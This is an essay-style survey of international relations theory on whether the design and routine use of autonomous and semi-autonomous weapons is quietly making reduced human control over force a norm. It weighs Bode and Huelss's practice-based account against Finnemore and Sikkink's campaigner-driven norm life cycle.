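# Whether military practice is making reduced human control over force a norm

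## Norms, human control and the question in dispute

Human control over force is the ability of people to understand, decide on and stop a particular attack. For most of the history of war nobody had to demand it, because a person drew the bow or pulled the trigger. International humanitarian law, the rules on conduct in war, still has no provision requiring that weapons remain under human control. Bode (2023), in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, considers the requirement part of that law's spirit, though not its letter. Governments began diplomatic discussions in 2013 about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

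Most governments in those talks accept that some human control must remain, but it is still undecided how much is enough and who decides. Some scholars of international relations, chiefly Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark and her co-author Hendrik Huelss, argue that armed forces have been deciding how much control is enough for decades, by building and operating weapons that leave people little to do. An older school expects campaigners and governments to decide it by arguing for a standard and persuading others to accept it.

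### Norm, law and habit

A norm is a shared understanding, written or unwritten, of what counts as appropriate behaviour for a given group. Bode and Watts (2021) point out in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, that a norm often reflects what one group considers suitable in a particular context and need not apply to everyone. A practice can be a norm without being morally right. In *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026), Bode gives the example of slavery, which was once a norm because people treated it as normal and appropriate, although it now looks repugnant.

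Queuing at a bus stop is a norm. In most places no statute requires it, but if someone walks to the front, the others glare or complain, and the queue-jumper usually knows why. Paying the fare is required by a written law, which an inspector can enforce with a fine. A commuter who always waits beside the same lamp post merely has a habit, and nobody has grounds to object if she stands somewhere else.

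The usual military example of a norm is the non-use of nuclear weapons. No state has exploded one in war since August 1945, although no state that owns them has joined the treaty that bans them. Fear of retaliation explains part of this restraint, though probably not all of it. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) follows the political scientist Nina Tannenwald in citing non-use as one of the strongest fundamental norms, meaning general standards of right and wrong. A government that broke it would be condemned even by states it had not harmed, whereas breaking a mere habit would cause surprise but no blame.

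A habit can become a norm, and much of the later argument depends on when that has happened. If a missile crew always tests its radios before its radar, that is a routine. Once instructors teach the sequence as the proper one and mark down crews that depart from it, the routine has become a standard of what works within an organisation, which Bode and Huelss call a procedural norm. Repetition alone does not show this change, because a crew may do something a thousand times and still regard it as a makeshift. Bode takes a wider view and counts the process of making something normal as part of how norms work, which makes it easier to say that a norm exists. Readers who want evidence that a practice is approved of, and not only frequent, will need more than this.

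Law is harder to establish than a norm. States create treaty law by agreeing to a text. They can also create customary law without one, but only if their conduct is general and they believe the law requires or permits it, a belief lawyers call opinio juris. Bode and Huelss concede that the practices they study fall far short of this. Few states have the most advanced weapons, and none announces a legal doctrine about how many seconds an operator should have. Bode and Huelss therefore write about norms. The drawback is that an unspoken norm has no signed text, so researchers have to infer it from designs, manuals, training and accident reports.

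Law and norms overlap. The protection of civilians, for example, is both a written rule and a widely shared moral standard. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, therefore treats legal norms, including softer ones such as voluntary declarations, as one kind of norm, and social norms, which are often implicit and rarely discussed in public, as another. Human control is both kinds. Governments have endorsed it in general terms in several declarations, but what it means in practice for an operator at a console remains mostly unwritten.

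### Three kinds of system

An air defence system shoots down aircraft or missiles. Its sensors detect and track an object, software helps to identify it and calculate an interception, and a gun or missile fires, in some modes without a further order. Designers automated these steps because fast, low-flying missiles leave a crew very little time to react. The Phalanx, an American gun that has protected warships since the late 1970s, can track and engage targets automatically.

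A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft that waits over an area, finds a target and explodes on it. The exact target may still be unknown at launch. Manufacturers mostly say their current models keep a human involved, but the Harpy, an early Israeli type built to destroy radars, can attack without anyone approving the particular target.

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets or courses of action to people who formally decide, but does not itself fire weapons. Militaries use it before a strike, when analysts sift surveillance data or planners draw up target lists, as in the American military's Project Maven.

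### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on these weapons often picture an attack as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, a scheme that goes back to the US Air Force officer John Boyd. In common usage a human is *in the loop* if he or she must approve each attack, *on the loop* if he or she can only supervise and override, and *out of the loop* if people have no part once the system is active. The roboticist Noel Sharkey offered a finer scale, which Bode and Watts adapt:

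1. People deliberate about a specific target before starting an attack.
2. People choose from a list of targets that a program suggests.
3. A program selects the target, and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects the target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects the target and starts the attack with no person involved.

Common usage puts level 3 "in the loop" because the system cannot act without human approval. Bode and Watts put it "on the loop" because the operator only reacts to what the program has selected. They add that levels 3 and 4 tend to merge in air defence. An operator may formally have to give approval, but when the system is running at machine speed, that approval works in practice like a time-limited veto. A government and its critics can therefore both describe the same battery truthfully and still put it in different categories.

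An operator who must approve the use of force sees a symbol that the software has labelled a hostile missile. To check that label, she would need to know what the sensors registered, how the program distinguishes missiles from airliners, where it tends to go wrong, and what else is flying nearby. Bode tells Ruigrok that operators sometimes have as little as ten seconds. The operator may have had almost nothing to do for hours beforehand, and so come to the decision without a clear picture of the situation. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence, may also influence her. The choice is formally hers, but she has little basis for refusing.

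The same can happen without a ten-second deadline. With decision-support software, the human choice may come hours after the analysis, yet Bode argues that people who receive a steady flow of machine-generated proposals can turn into cogs in a larger process. The difficulty here comes more from the number of earlier steps at which software has narrowed what the decision-maker sees than from time pressure in a single attack.

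A short decision time does not prove that human control is missing. A captain who switches a gun to automatic in open sea, after confirming that no civilian aircraft are near, has made a real decision before the gun fires. A soldier with a rifle may also have less than ten seconds to decide. A fair assessment has to consider the arrangements around the operator as well as the operator.

### What makes control meaningful

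The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase *meaningful human control* in 2013 to describe control that is substantive, not merely formal. In a later paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without clearly understanding what is happening, does not exercise substantive control. That rules out the most extreme cases. For other cases, Bode and Watts draw three components of meaningful human control from two publications, one by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, and one by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

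The technological component consists of limits built into the weapon. Designers can restrict the types of target it will attack, make its behaviour predictable and give it fail-safes. The conditional component limits how long the weapon may run, where it may be used and against what, and includes exclusion zones or warnings to keep civilians away. The human-machine interaction component requires the operator to understand how the system works, supervise it and be able to switch it off.

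Both publications say that control requires attention to all three, and neither ranks them. By that standard, air defence looks fairly safe. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots did not regard systems such as the Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome as a problem, because they work within tight parameters in relatively controlled settings, target munitions rather than people, and let a human override them.

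Bode and Watts disagree and treat human-machine interaction as decisive, because it concerns the moment when someone uses the weapon. They set three conditions for it. The operator must have a working understanding of how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses; know enough about the situation; and be able to question what the machine proposes. It must also be possible to abort the attack. Their case for ranking human-machine interaction first rests largely on accidents in which air defence crews, working under the usual limits, shot down airliners or friendly aircraft.

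This ranking affects whether a weapon counts as being under human control. A naval gun that fires only at incoming missiles is under close control if the test is limits on place and target, but it may hardly be under control if the test is what its operator can understand and question in the time available. The claim that practice has lowered human control therefore combines a finding about how crews work with a choice about which component matters most, and one could accept the finding but reject the choice.

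### The dispute

The main forum for the diplomatic debate is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 United Nations treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons through separate protocols, including one that pre-emptively banned blinding lasers. The parties, who work by consensus, took up autonomous weapons in 2013, held informal expert meetings in Geneva from 2014 and created a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. Amoroso and Tamburrini report in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* that most delegations there stressed the importance of human control, including many that had not endorsed it as a formal requirement, and that the ICRC has called for binding rules. In November 2023, the parties asked the group to formulate elements of a possible instrument, without prejudging its nature. The Science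 Diplomat (2026) reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that governments in Geneva agreed in November 2026 to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft them. The governments again left open whether the rules will be legally binding.

The phrase "meaningful human control" suited such talks because it was vague. Moyes said that Article 36 wanted to open a space for discussion, and delegations that could not agree on what "autonomous" meant could at least agree that humans should keep control. But the phrase still needs a more specific meaning, and the two schools disagree about where that meaning comes from.

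On one account, the norm's content will come from persuasion. Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the classic statement of this view, traces a norm through a life cycle that begins with norm entrepreneurs, people, organisations or states that deliberately promote a new standard and try to persuade others to accept it. For autonomous weapons, on this account, a small group coins a phrase, a coalition takes it to Geneva, sympathetic governments adopt it, and if enough others follow, a treaty defines it. Until then the standard is unsettled, and the way crews use their missile batteries is to be judged later, against the future standard.

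On the practice-based account, norms can arise from what militaries repeatedly do, without anyone debating or intending them. Bode argues that states have been setting the required quality of human control in this way since at least the 1960s, through successive design decisions and operating procedures, and that under the resulting norm a reduced human role counts as appropriate. Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, observes that diplomats treat autonomous weapons as a future problem, although weapons already in service have shaped how states think about human control.

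The two camps disagree about whether a standard is already in place and how much a negotiated text could change it, but their views are partly compatible. Bode and Huelss accept that open debate produces norms, but object that scholars have studied almost nothing else. The dispute is also not between supporters and opponents of regulation, since Bode herself hopes for binding international law.

If persuasion decides which norms states adopt, a treaty can override existing practice. Most states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines, for example, after armies had laid them for decades. Negotiators on autonomous weapons could then define human control as strictly as they can persuade one another to, and assess every system in service against that definition.

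If practice is decisive, the same negotiators could agree on a treaty and change little, because practice would already have weakened the standard it sets. An article might oblige states to keep all weapons under meaningful human control, and a government whose operators have ten seconds to accept or refuse the software's proposal could declare that it complies. Other governments could object, but at least 89 states operate air defence systems, and many would be calling their own procedures into question.

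Bode describes two ways military practice could affect the law of war more widely. It may gradually change how states understand the law's core provisions, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Or the provisions may keep their agreed meaning while armed forces follow a different standard, so that the law no longer governs how attacks are carried out.

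## The theory that practice makes norms

Bode and Huelss are constructivists, international relations scholars who explain what states do partly by the ideas states share. They first cautiously set out the practice-based account in 2018. They thought no weapon in operation yet selected its targets with full independence, so they wrote mostly about what such weapons might do to norms, with American drone strikes as the nearest precedent. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), they dropped much of this caution. They took air defence as their main case and described a "silent" making of norms that was already under way. In *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality* (2024), they extended the idea to civilian uses of AI.

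### What earlier constructivists left out

Bode and Huelss complain that their fellow constructivists looked for the origin of norms almost entirely in debate. In the late 1990s constructivists studied how campaigners and governments persuaded others to accept a standard. From the mid-2000s another group, among them the political scientist Antje Wiener, objected that this made norms look too settled, and studied how people in different places dispute what a norm means. Bode and Huelss object that these disputes, too, are mostly verbal. A practical reason for the bias is that political scientists can read transcripts of what diplomats say, but may find no record of an engineer's decision about how much time an operator has to press a button.

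Bode and Huelss also complain that constructivists studied only fundamental norms, such as human rights or the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons. Armies also follow other standards, including efficiency, discipline, obedience to orders, survival and defeating the enemy. They call conduct that meets these standards procedurally appropriate, and distinguish it from conduct that satisfies the law and the public. A strike can be quick, cheap and properly ordered and still be unacceptable to the public. Some conduct meets both sets of standards. Keeping one's own soldiers out of danger, for example, is efficient, and voters tend to approve of it.

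The neglect of procedural norms is hard to deny. The charge about debate needs some qualification, because Wiener allows that people can contest a norm through actions as well as words. Bode and Huelss acknowledged this in 2024 and narrowed their charge, replying that studies of contestation through conduct still cover only what people do in public. Such studies miss conduct that outsiders never see, including much of what happens in weapons laboratories, training centres and control rooms.

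### From a design choice to a shared standard

The process usually starts with a decision about speed. When an uncrewed weapon needs an order from a person, it must transmit its sensor data and wait for a reply. Bode and Huelss point out that this exchange slows the weapon down and gives an enemy a radio link to jam. An engineer who removes the exchange has solved a technical problem and probably does not think she is taking a position on human control.

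Bode draws on science and technology studies, whose scholars deny that devices are neutral tools, because a device changes the choices open to its users. For example, an operator who can only veto an attack has a different job from one who must order it. Bode told Ruigrok that design choices determine how far people can understand and question a system's output, and that there are limits to what anyone can change once the system is in use.

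Use of the system then becomes routine as armed forces train and drill crews on it and run it every day. Huelss (2019) observes in *Deciding on Appropriate Use of Force* that manuals and training set some of the resulting procedures, but that more often procedures develop where no guideline exists or depart from one that does. A researcher who reads only the written rules may therefore miss the standard that crews actually follow.

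At some point the routine becomes the accepted way to do the job. Bode and Huelss describe this change with two terms from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen. People following a *logic of consequences* ask what an action will achieve, while those following a *logic of appropriateness* ask what someone in their position ought to do. Bode and Huelss suggest that the first way of thinking can lead to the second. For example, one crew might switch to automatic mode because it works, and a later crew might do so because that is what competent crews do. The theory depends heavily on this step, but in 2018 they offered it only as a possibility and did not show a case in which it had happened.

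Other armed forces then follow, because once one military has a faster weapon, its rivals and allies worry about falling behind. Bode and Huelss quote a complaint in a 2011 British defence ministry document that "conceptual thinking lags behind the art of the currently possible". Money adds to the pressure, since machines do not need medical or disability payments. Bode and Huelss cite an estimate that the United States spent $213 billion on such payments to veterans between 2001 and 2016.

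All this may not be imitation. Two navies that face the same low-flying missile may buy similar guns without either caring what the other considers proper. The large number of states with air defence systems would then reflect a common threat. Bode and Huelss's argument requires that states also learn from one another what role for the operator is acceptable.

Finally, practice fills in a norm that diplomats have left vague. States have endorsed human control, or something close to it, in the guiding principles of the Geneva expert group, in the call to action from a 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague, and in a political declaration that the United States issued the same year. Bode argues in her 2025 policy note that these texts leave the required quality of control unclear, and that established patterns of use define it without anyone having planned the resulting norm. For example,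 an official who wants to know what "human oversight" means for a missile battery can look at how batteries already work.

This sequence need not lead to less human control. Armed forces are built around command, and Bode and Huelss mention American programmes for autonomous weapons that the military cancelled after considerable investment, as well as a "cultural disinclination" among officers to hand attack decisions to software. These are also procedural norms, and they favour human control. Bode and Huelss expect speed and efficiency to prevail, but that is a forecast based on where weapons development seems to be heading, and someone could accept the mechanism and doubt the forecast. Bode's advice to governments assumes that the outcome is still open, since she wants them to change their practices so that routine supports human control.

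### Wiener's order reversed

Wiener sorts norms into three types by how general they are, how precise their instructions are, and how much people argue about them on ethical grounds. The examples in the last column are from air defence.

| Type of norm | Generality | Precision | Ethical dispute | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental norm | High | Low | High | Protect civilians |
| Organising principle | Medium | Medium | Medium | A commander answers for each engagement |
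| Standardised procedure | Low | High | Low | The checks a crew makes before it fires |

Bode and Huelss find the sorting useful and identify Wiener's standardised procedures with their own procedural norms, but they reject the ranking. In Wiener's scheme, as they read it, principles and procedures merely carry out the fundamental norms above them, and procedures have little moral content of their own. Bode and Huelss think principles and procedures can also shape fundamental norms. A fundamental norm is too general to apply directly, so somebody has to decide the details, and those details may end up determining what the norm means.

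Suppose a navy's procedure requires crews to treat any aircraft as hostile if it fails to answer two radio calls. The wording of the duty to spare civilians hasn't changed, but in practice the crew now treats an aircraft as civilian only if it answers the radio. Legislators may debate the protection of civilians without ever hearing of this procedure. Bode and Huelss suggest that procedures may be more powerful because so few people dispute them.

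The example also shows where the reversal could fail. If the crew shoots down an airliner whose radio was broken, the public will probably judge the procedure by the old standard and find it inadequate. The fundamental norm would then still have a meaning separate from the procedure, and people would be using that meaning to condemn the practice. The procedure would have redefined the norm only if people no longer saw a difference between the two. An official could then tell the bereaved that the crew made both calls, and most listeners would accept this as a sufficient answer.

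### Saying, doing and making normal

In her 2023 article on the use of force, Bode distinguishes practices of saying from practices of doing. A government engages in practices of saying when it defends an air strike at the United Nations or proposes a new reading of the right to self-defence. Engineers, instructors and crews engage in practices of doing when they design, teach and operate a weapon, often out of public sight. Bode treats the distinction as an idealisation, and an instructor who explains a drill while demonstrating it is doing both. She uses it to include understandings that people express only through what they do.

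She then gives norms two dimensions. They prescribe what people ought to do, and they make some ways of acting seem ordinary through repetition. In the familiar case, the prescription comes first. For example, legislators ban smoking in restaurants, most people comply, and after some years smoke-free restaurants seem ordinary. Bode and Huelss are interested in the opposite order, in which people first get used to something and then come to regard it as right.

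Huelss developed this reversal most fully in *Norms are what machines make of them* (2020), drawing on lectures the French philosopher Michel Foucault gave in 1977 and 1978. Foucault contrasted two ways of governing. In the first, which he called discipline, an authority starts with a model of correct conduct and trains people to fit it. Officials using the second, an apparatus of security, measure a population, calculate what is usual in it, and adopt the result as their norm. Huelss argues that weapons with autonomous functions increasingly belong to the second, because their software gives its users a picture of what is normal.

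His main example is SKYNET, an American surveillance programme that used data from 55 million mobile phone users in Pakistan to find likely couriers for terrorist networks. The software analysed how most people moved and marked unusual patterns as suspicious. Huelss had reported a year earlier that it identified the Al Jazeera journalist Ahmad Zaidan as a possible member of al-Qaeda because of journeys and calls he had made for his investigative work.

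The case is disturbing, but "norm" has two meanings here. SKYNET calculated a statistical average, and no Pakistani had any duty to travel like the average phone user. The norm in dispute is what American officials regard as a sufficient reason to kill someone. Huelss connects the two by arguing that the calculation also establishes when force is appropriate. That may be true, but only if the officials accept an unusual travel pattern as a good reason for a strike, which software cannot do for them. Huelss himself notes that a list of suspicious patterns does not automatically become a list of people to kill.

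### Practices without customary law

In international law, *state practice*, in the singular, means the general and consistent conduct that creates customary law when accompanied by the legal belief called opinio juris. Bode writes of *state practices*, in the plural, using the sociological sense of any patterned way of doing things in a social setting. A drill that three navies follow is a practice in this sense even if a fourth navy does the opposite and none of them has a legal opinion about it. Bode can therefore study conduct long before a court would consider it.

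The legal conditions are useful, however, because opinio juris separates custom in the legal sense from other customs. Governments almost always roll out a red carpet for a visiting head of state, but no one infers that the law obliges them to, because everybody knows they do it out of courtesy. Bode drops the requirement of a legal belief, but she defines a norm as a shared understanding of what is appropriate, so she still needs some evidence of what people think, even if they are not thinking about law.

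Bode distinguishes an international legal order from a wider normative order to explain how unwritten norms can affect law without becoming law. The legal order consists of treaties, protocols, declarations, resolutions and established custom. The normative order includes all the interpretations of these texts that states accept, as well as understandings unrelated to law, such as a shared view of what works. New norms can enter the normative order from above, when states write them down, or from below, through practice. Some later become law, but even those that never do may change how governments read existing law.

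When the two orders largely match, states know what to expect from one another, and Bode thinks the law then restrains them better. When the orders diverge, "contested areas" emerge between them, in which some states use force in ways that go beyond what others accept. She considers the law on force especially prone to this because its terms are open to interpretation and because it permits some uses of force as well as forbidding others. A government that wants to attack can present the attack as self-defence, and the more interpretations of self-defence there are, the more easily it will find one that fits. Bode expects the damage to come slowly and indirectly.

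Bode builds on the work of the political scientist Ian Hurd, who is more sceptical than she is. According to Bode, he thinks it futile to look for a shared core in this body of law because no objective standard of legality exists. She answers that a researcher can find out which understandings states share, and how many states share them, without an objective standard. This seems right, and it gives her distinction a practical use.

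Practice can differ from law without loosening restraint, though. Armed forces sometimes give their troops rules of engagement that are stricter than the law of war. Bode accepts that practice can strengthen law as well as weaken it. A divergence between practice and law over human control would therefore be alarming only if practice were shown to be the less restrictive of the two.

### Whether regular behaviour is already a norm

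People regularly do things they consider wrong or merely expedient. On many motorways, most drivers exceed the speed limit. Some think they are entitled to, while others feel slightly guilty. An observer who recorded only their speeds could not tell which attitude was more common. Similarly, a crew may leave its gun on automatic because it has only a few seconds to react, while believing that a human should decide.

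The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used this difference to separate rules from habits. People share a habit if they behave alike, but a social rule exists only if at least some of them also treat the behaviour as a standard, criticise those who depart from it, and regard the criticism as justified.

Bode and Huelss quote a related view from Moritz Kütt and Jens Steffek, who hold that a norm exists "independently of the behavior that it guides or regulates". They reply that norms emerge in the context of practices. This does not fully answer Kütt and Steffek, because a norm may originate in behaviour and still differ from it once the norm exists. If the norm and the behaviour were the same thing, nobody could break the norm.

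Bode's wider concept of norms, which includes making things normal, answers the objection largely by definition. Anyone who adopts it still faces the original question of which norms people would defend and which they would be glad to be rid of.

A better reply draws on the idea of procedural norms. Efficiency is a standard that a crew can fail to meet. Instructors will fault a crew that engages too slowly, so there is an "ought" in the control room even if no one there ever discusses ethics. Military routine is therefore more than a set of habits, but this does not yet show that a reduced human role is part of the standard. The "ought" concerns speed, and a navy could insist on speed while regretting the loss of human judgment. The practice-based account needs evidence that armed forces accept that loss as proper, not just that they value speed.

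When Bode discusses targeted killing by drone, she asks whether the practice has merely become normal or has also come to seem right. She leaves the question open because only a handful of states regularly engage in it and many others have kept silent, which she says adds to the uncertainty. Yet she describes a norm on human control as having emerged through a largely silent process. Treating the two cases differently is partly defensible, because far more states operate air defence systems than kill suspects with drones, so states that are silent about these systems are often also using them. But states can buy and use the systems with different attitudes to them, so her doubt about drones applies here too.

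Wiener's work suggests a competing description of the same conduct. She counts neglect and disregard among the ways people can contest a norm without words. On this reading, a military that leaves its operators with little control is disregarding an existing norm of human control, and no new norm has replaced it. Because the conduct is the same under either description, choosing between them requires knowing how the people involved respond when somebody accuses them of having too little control. If they are embarrassed or make excuses, the old norm is still in force.

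Other scholars who connect practices with norms have not settled the matter. Bode wrote in 2023 that the attempt to connect them had only just begun. Simon Frankel Pratt prefers the term "normative configurations", which doesn't imply a single, clearly defined rule. A researcher could use it to describe a mixture of drills, equipment and attitudes in an air defence unit without claiming that a new norm has emerged. Jason Ralph and Jess Gifkins study claims to competence in the UN Security Council in the context of the responsibility to protect, the principle that states must protect populations from mass atrocities. Their subject illustrates that practitioners can be good at something, and recognise one another as good at it, while a standard from outside the practice still applies to them. Similarly, a crew may be skilled at running a missile battery even if the battery leaves too little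 to human judgment.

Referees have mostly received the theory well. The journal Open Research Europe, which publishes its reviewers' verdicts, recorded two approvals and one approval with reservations for the revised essay by Huelss and Bode.

### Whether a silent norm could be disproved

The claim that a norm exists is hard to refute when nobody states the norm. If delegates in Geneva speak approvingly of air defence systems, this seems to confirm that they accept a reduced human role, but never mentioning the systems also fits the theory, which predicts that the norm will go unstated. Bode finds that participants in the talks have ignored the emerging norm, distanced themselves from it or positively acknowledged it, and she contrasts all three reactions with scrutinising it. A sceptic may well wonder whether the delegates could have done anything that she would have counted as evidence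 against the norm's existence.

Bode and Huelss made this problem worse in 2024 by writing that practices and norms are inseparable at the most basic level, and that researchers can hardly ever separate the normal from the normative in real cases. If this were strictly true, researchers could never observe a practice that had become normal without becoming a norm. No evidence could then refute the claim that practice makes norms, but the claim would also provide little information about armies.

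Elsewhere Bode makes a more limited claim, which strengthens her position. She says that not every practice creates or changes a norm, that a practice's weight depends on who performs it and how many do, and that it is an open empirical question whether contested practices fully enter the normative order. These qualifications leave room for her to be wrong about a particular case.

It also means she has to find out what happens in places closed to outsiders. Bode and Huelss recommend interviewing people and observing them directly at work, methods sociologists have long used to study practices that leave few written traces. Bode attended the Geneva talks between 2017 and 2021 and interviewed experts. Diplomats are a good source for practices of saying, but for the design and use of the weapons she has relied mainly on open-source data. These data rarely include what an operator thought of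 the procedure.

Some findings would count against Bode's argument. For example, several governments might review their air defence procedures of their own accord, conclude that their operators had too little control, and redesign the systems at some cost. Bode finds this kind of scrutiny missing. If it occurred, it would be hard to maintain that those governments had regarded the operators' reduced role as appropriate.

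One could also look at what crews do when they have more time. Automatic fire may be the only option against a supersonic missile, so a crew's reliance on it is weak evidence of what the crew thinks proper. A slow drone may leave several minutes to decide. If humans have a reduced role only because time is short, operators should take the decision back when they can, and their superiors should want them to. If they still leave it to the software, and nobody sees a reason to do otherwise, the practice has continued without the necessity that first justified it. That would be much better evidence of a norm, although tiredness or lack of training could produce the same behaviour.

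### Telling a norm from a habit

Where a norm exists, people who depart from it have to explain themselves. If reduced human control were the norm in an air defence unit, an operator would have to justify overriding the software but not going along with it. Huelss discusses an incident that comes close to this. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The military cleared the crew of wrongdoing because it had followed procedures, and went on using the Patriot. Huelss concludes that a procedural norm of acceptable human control had emerged.

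The incident only partly supports him. It shows that following the procedure was a valid excuse, but not that a crew that hesitated would have needed an excuse. Investigators may also clear soldiers because it would be unfair to punish them for doing as they were told, even if they think the procedure is bad. The changes they asked the military to make would be more informative than their decision about the crew.

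Formal teaching is another sign that a practice has become a norm rather than a habit. According to the British inquiry that Huelss cites, Patriot crews were "trained to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Instructors therefore taught trust in the machine deliberately, and it was not just a weakness of tired operators. New recruits pick up habits too, but usually as tips and shortcuts that an instructor would not put in an examination. To tell a norm from a habit, a researcher would want to know how instructors graded trainees who questioned a correct identification, and whether trainees who never questioned anything got better marks.

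Actors also cite norms as precedents. Bode reports that some states in the Geneva talks have held up existing weapon systems as a gold standard of meaningful human control. A mere habit cannot serve as a precedent, because "we have always done it this way" persuades only those who think that way was right. Even if these states cite precedents out of self-interest, to protect their weapons from new rules, they choose arguments that they expect others to accept, and the others' reactions show whether they judged correctly.

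Training and discipline can establish a norm within one armed force, or among forces that train together. A norm among states requires governments to recognise one another's practice as proper, for instance by citing it, adopting it with approval, or not objecting when they have reason to. An American instructor's grading sheet cannot show what the Indian or Brazilian government considers an acceptable role for an operator.

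## The theory that campaigners make norms

The older theory of norms relies on governments explaining their actions in public, which they do far more often than missile crews. The United States, for example, gave reasons for insisting on keeping landmines in South Korea, and Finnemore and Sikkink take this as a sign that it recognised an emerging norm against the mines. They treat a norm as separate from the conduct it guides so that they can ask whether norms change what states do.

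### The life cycle of a norm

In this theory, a norm begins with people who promote it. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, came away from the battle of Solferino in 1859 convinced that armies should treat the wounded and their medics as neutral. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured doctors and medical supplies as spoils of war. Dunant helped found the organisation that became the ICRC, which promoted the cause through the first Geneva Convention. Finnemore and Sikkink doubt that narrow self-interest motivates most norm entrepreneurs, and point instead to empathy, altruism and belief in the cause. Campaigners agree, though people generally describe their own motives favourably. In the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners, Hine-Wai Loose of the group Control Arms calls it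 a moral obligation to let people in the worst situations know that someone is trying to stop what is happening.

Entrepreneurs then have to win over governments. Non-governmental organisations can seldom force a powerful state to act, so they try to persuade governments that a practice that seems natural is wrong. Many proposed norms fail at this stage. If enough governments agree, the norm reaches a tipping point, after which other states adopt it much faster. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of all states have accepted the norm, which today would be about 65 of the 193 members of the United Nations.

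Finnemore and Sikkink illustrate their one-third estimate with two cases. Campaigners for women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to win the vote in twenty countries, then roughly a third of the world's states. Until 1930, no government gave way without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. About 48 more countries followed in the next twenty years, even where there was no such pressure. In the second case, about 60 states supported the landmine ban in May 1997, and more than 120 signed it that December. Because both norms succeeded, these cases do not show how many others reached a third of states and then stalled. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has explained why tipping happens, and they offer the fraction only as a tentative hypothesis.

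It also matters which states agree. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they produced landmines, unlike countries that neither made nor used them. Moral standing can also make a state critical, as it did for South Africa under Nelson Mandela. Not every critical state has to join, and the landmine ban spread although the United States refused to support the treaty. For autonomous weapons, the critical states would presumably include the largest developers, among them China, Russia and the United States.

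Well over a third of states operate air defence systems, but operating them is not the same as accepting the norm Bode describes, so this number does not prove that the norm has passed its tipping point.

In the second stage, the *cascade*, governments adopt the norm largely because of what others will think of them. Leaders want their state to look legitimate, especially to their own citizens, who compare it with other states, and they want to belong and be well regarded. Early supporters appeal to these motives with praise, criticism and sometimes sanctions, so a government may adopt the norm without having changed its mind. The cascade can start without a treaty, but a treaty helps because it settles what counts as breaking the norm, which governments have not yet done for human control.

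In the third stage, *internalisation*, people stop discussing the norm because they take it for granted. Few people now debate whether women should vote, for example. Professions pass norms on through training, and repetition can turn compliance into habit. Finnemore and Sikkink also allow that new procedures can lead states to shared norms gradually and inadvertently, which is close to what Bode and Huelss later argued. But Finnemore and Sikkink make this point when explaining how norms become entrenched, and they do not treat it as a usual way for norms to begin.

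People follow an internalised norm without comment, so it looks much like one that nobody has ever debated. A researcher can tell the two apart only by studying the norm's history. If the life-cycle theory is right, people once argued about the norms they now follow without comment.

### How campaigners persuade

Campaigners try to shape how others see a problem, which scholars call framing. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little progress while people called the practice "female circumcision", because many people approve of circumcising boys. They made much more progress when they called it mutilation and campaigned against it as violence against women. The new description also tied their demand to well-established human rights norms, a method known as grafting. An older prohibition on poison similarly strengthened the ban on chemical weapons.

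Campaigners shame a government by showing that its conduct does not match its words and by holding its leaders personally responsible. Finnemore and Sikkink compare the effect to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their behaviour has bad consequences they cannot easily put right. People relieve this discomfort by changing their behaviour or their attitudes. Shaming therefore requires a leader who already accepts the standard, or at least wants to seem to. An official who thinks ten seconds is ample time for an operator to decide will not be ashamed of a system that allows it. Campaigners can also use praise. During the landmine negotiations, they published lists of governments that supported a ban as well as those that objected.

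Finnemore and Sikkink cite work by Sikkink and Margaret Keck, who argue that campaigns do especially well when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people and the chain from cause to harm is short. The chain is short when a child steps on a mine and loses a leg. With an air defence system, it may run from a programmer's decision, through a training course, to an operator who had no time to check the screen, and a photograph of the wreckage shows none of these steps.

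Campaigners also choose where to press their case. In the CCW, a single government can block an agreement. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions each moved elsewhere after one failed attempt there. Opponents of autonomous weapons stayed for two conference cycles spanning ten years, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*.

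### Those who defend the status quo

Finnemore and Sikkink say much less about the people who resist new norms. Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, calls them norm antipreneurs, actors who defend an entrenched norm against challengers. He thinks scholars had concentrated on norms that changed, because change is easier to notice, and so came to expect resistance to fail.

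Antipreneurs can deny that there is a problem, and if that fails, they can attack the proposed solution as untested. They need to win only one of these arguments, whereas the campaigners must win both. Institutional rules often help antipreneurs. Where a decision requires consensus or a large majority, a few states can block it, which also denies the new norm a precedent. They can also delay decisions. In 2007 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked for a new adviser and more money to promote the responsibility to protect. Opponents on the committee that sets UN budgets held up his request until 2010.

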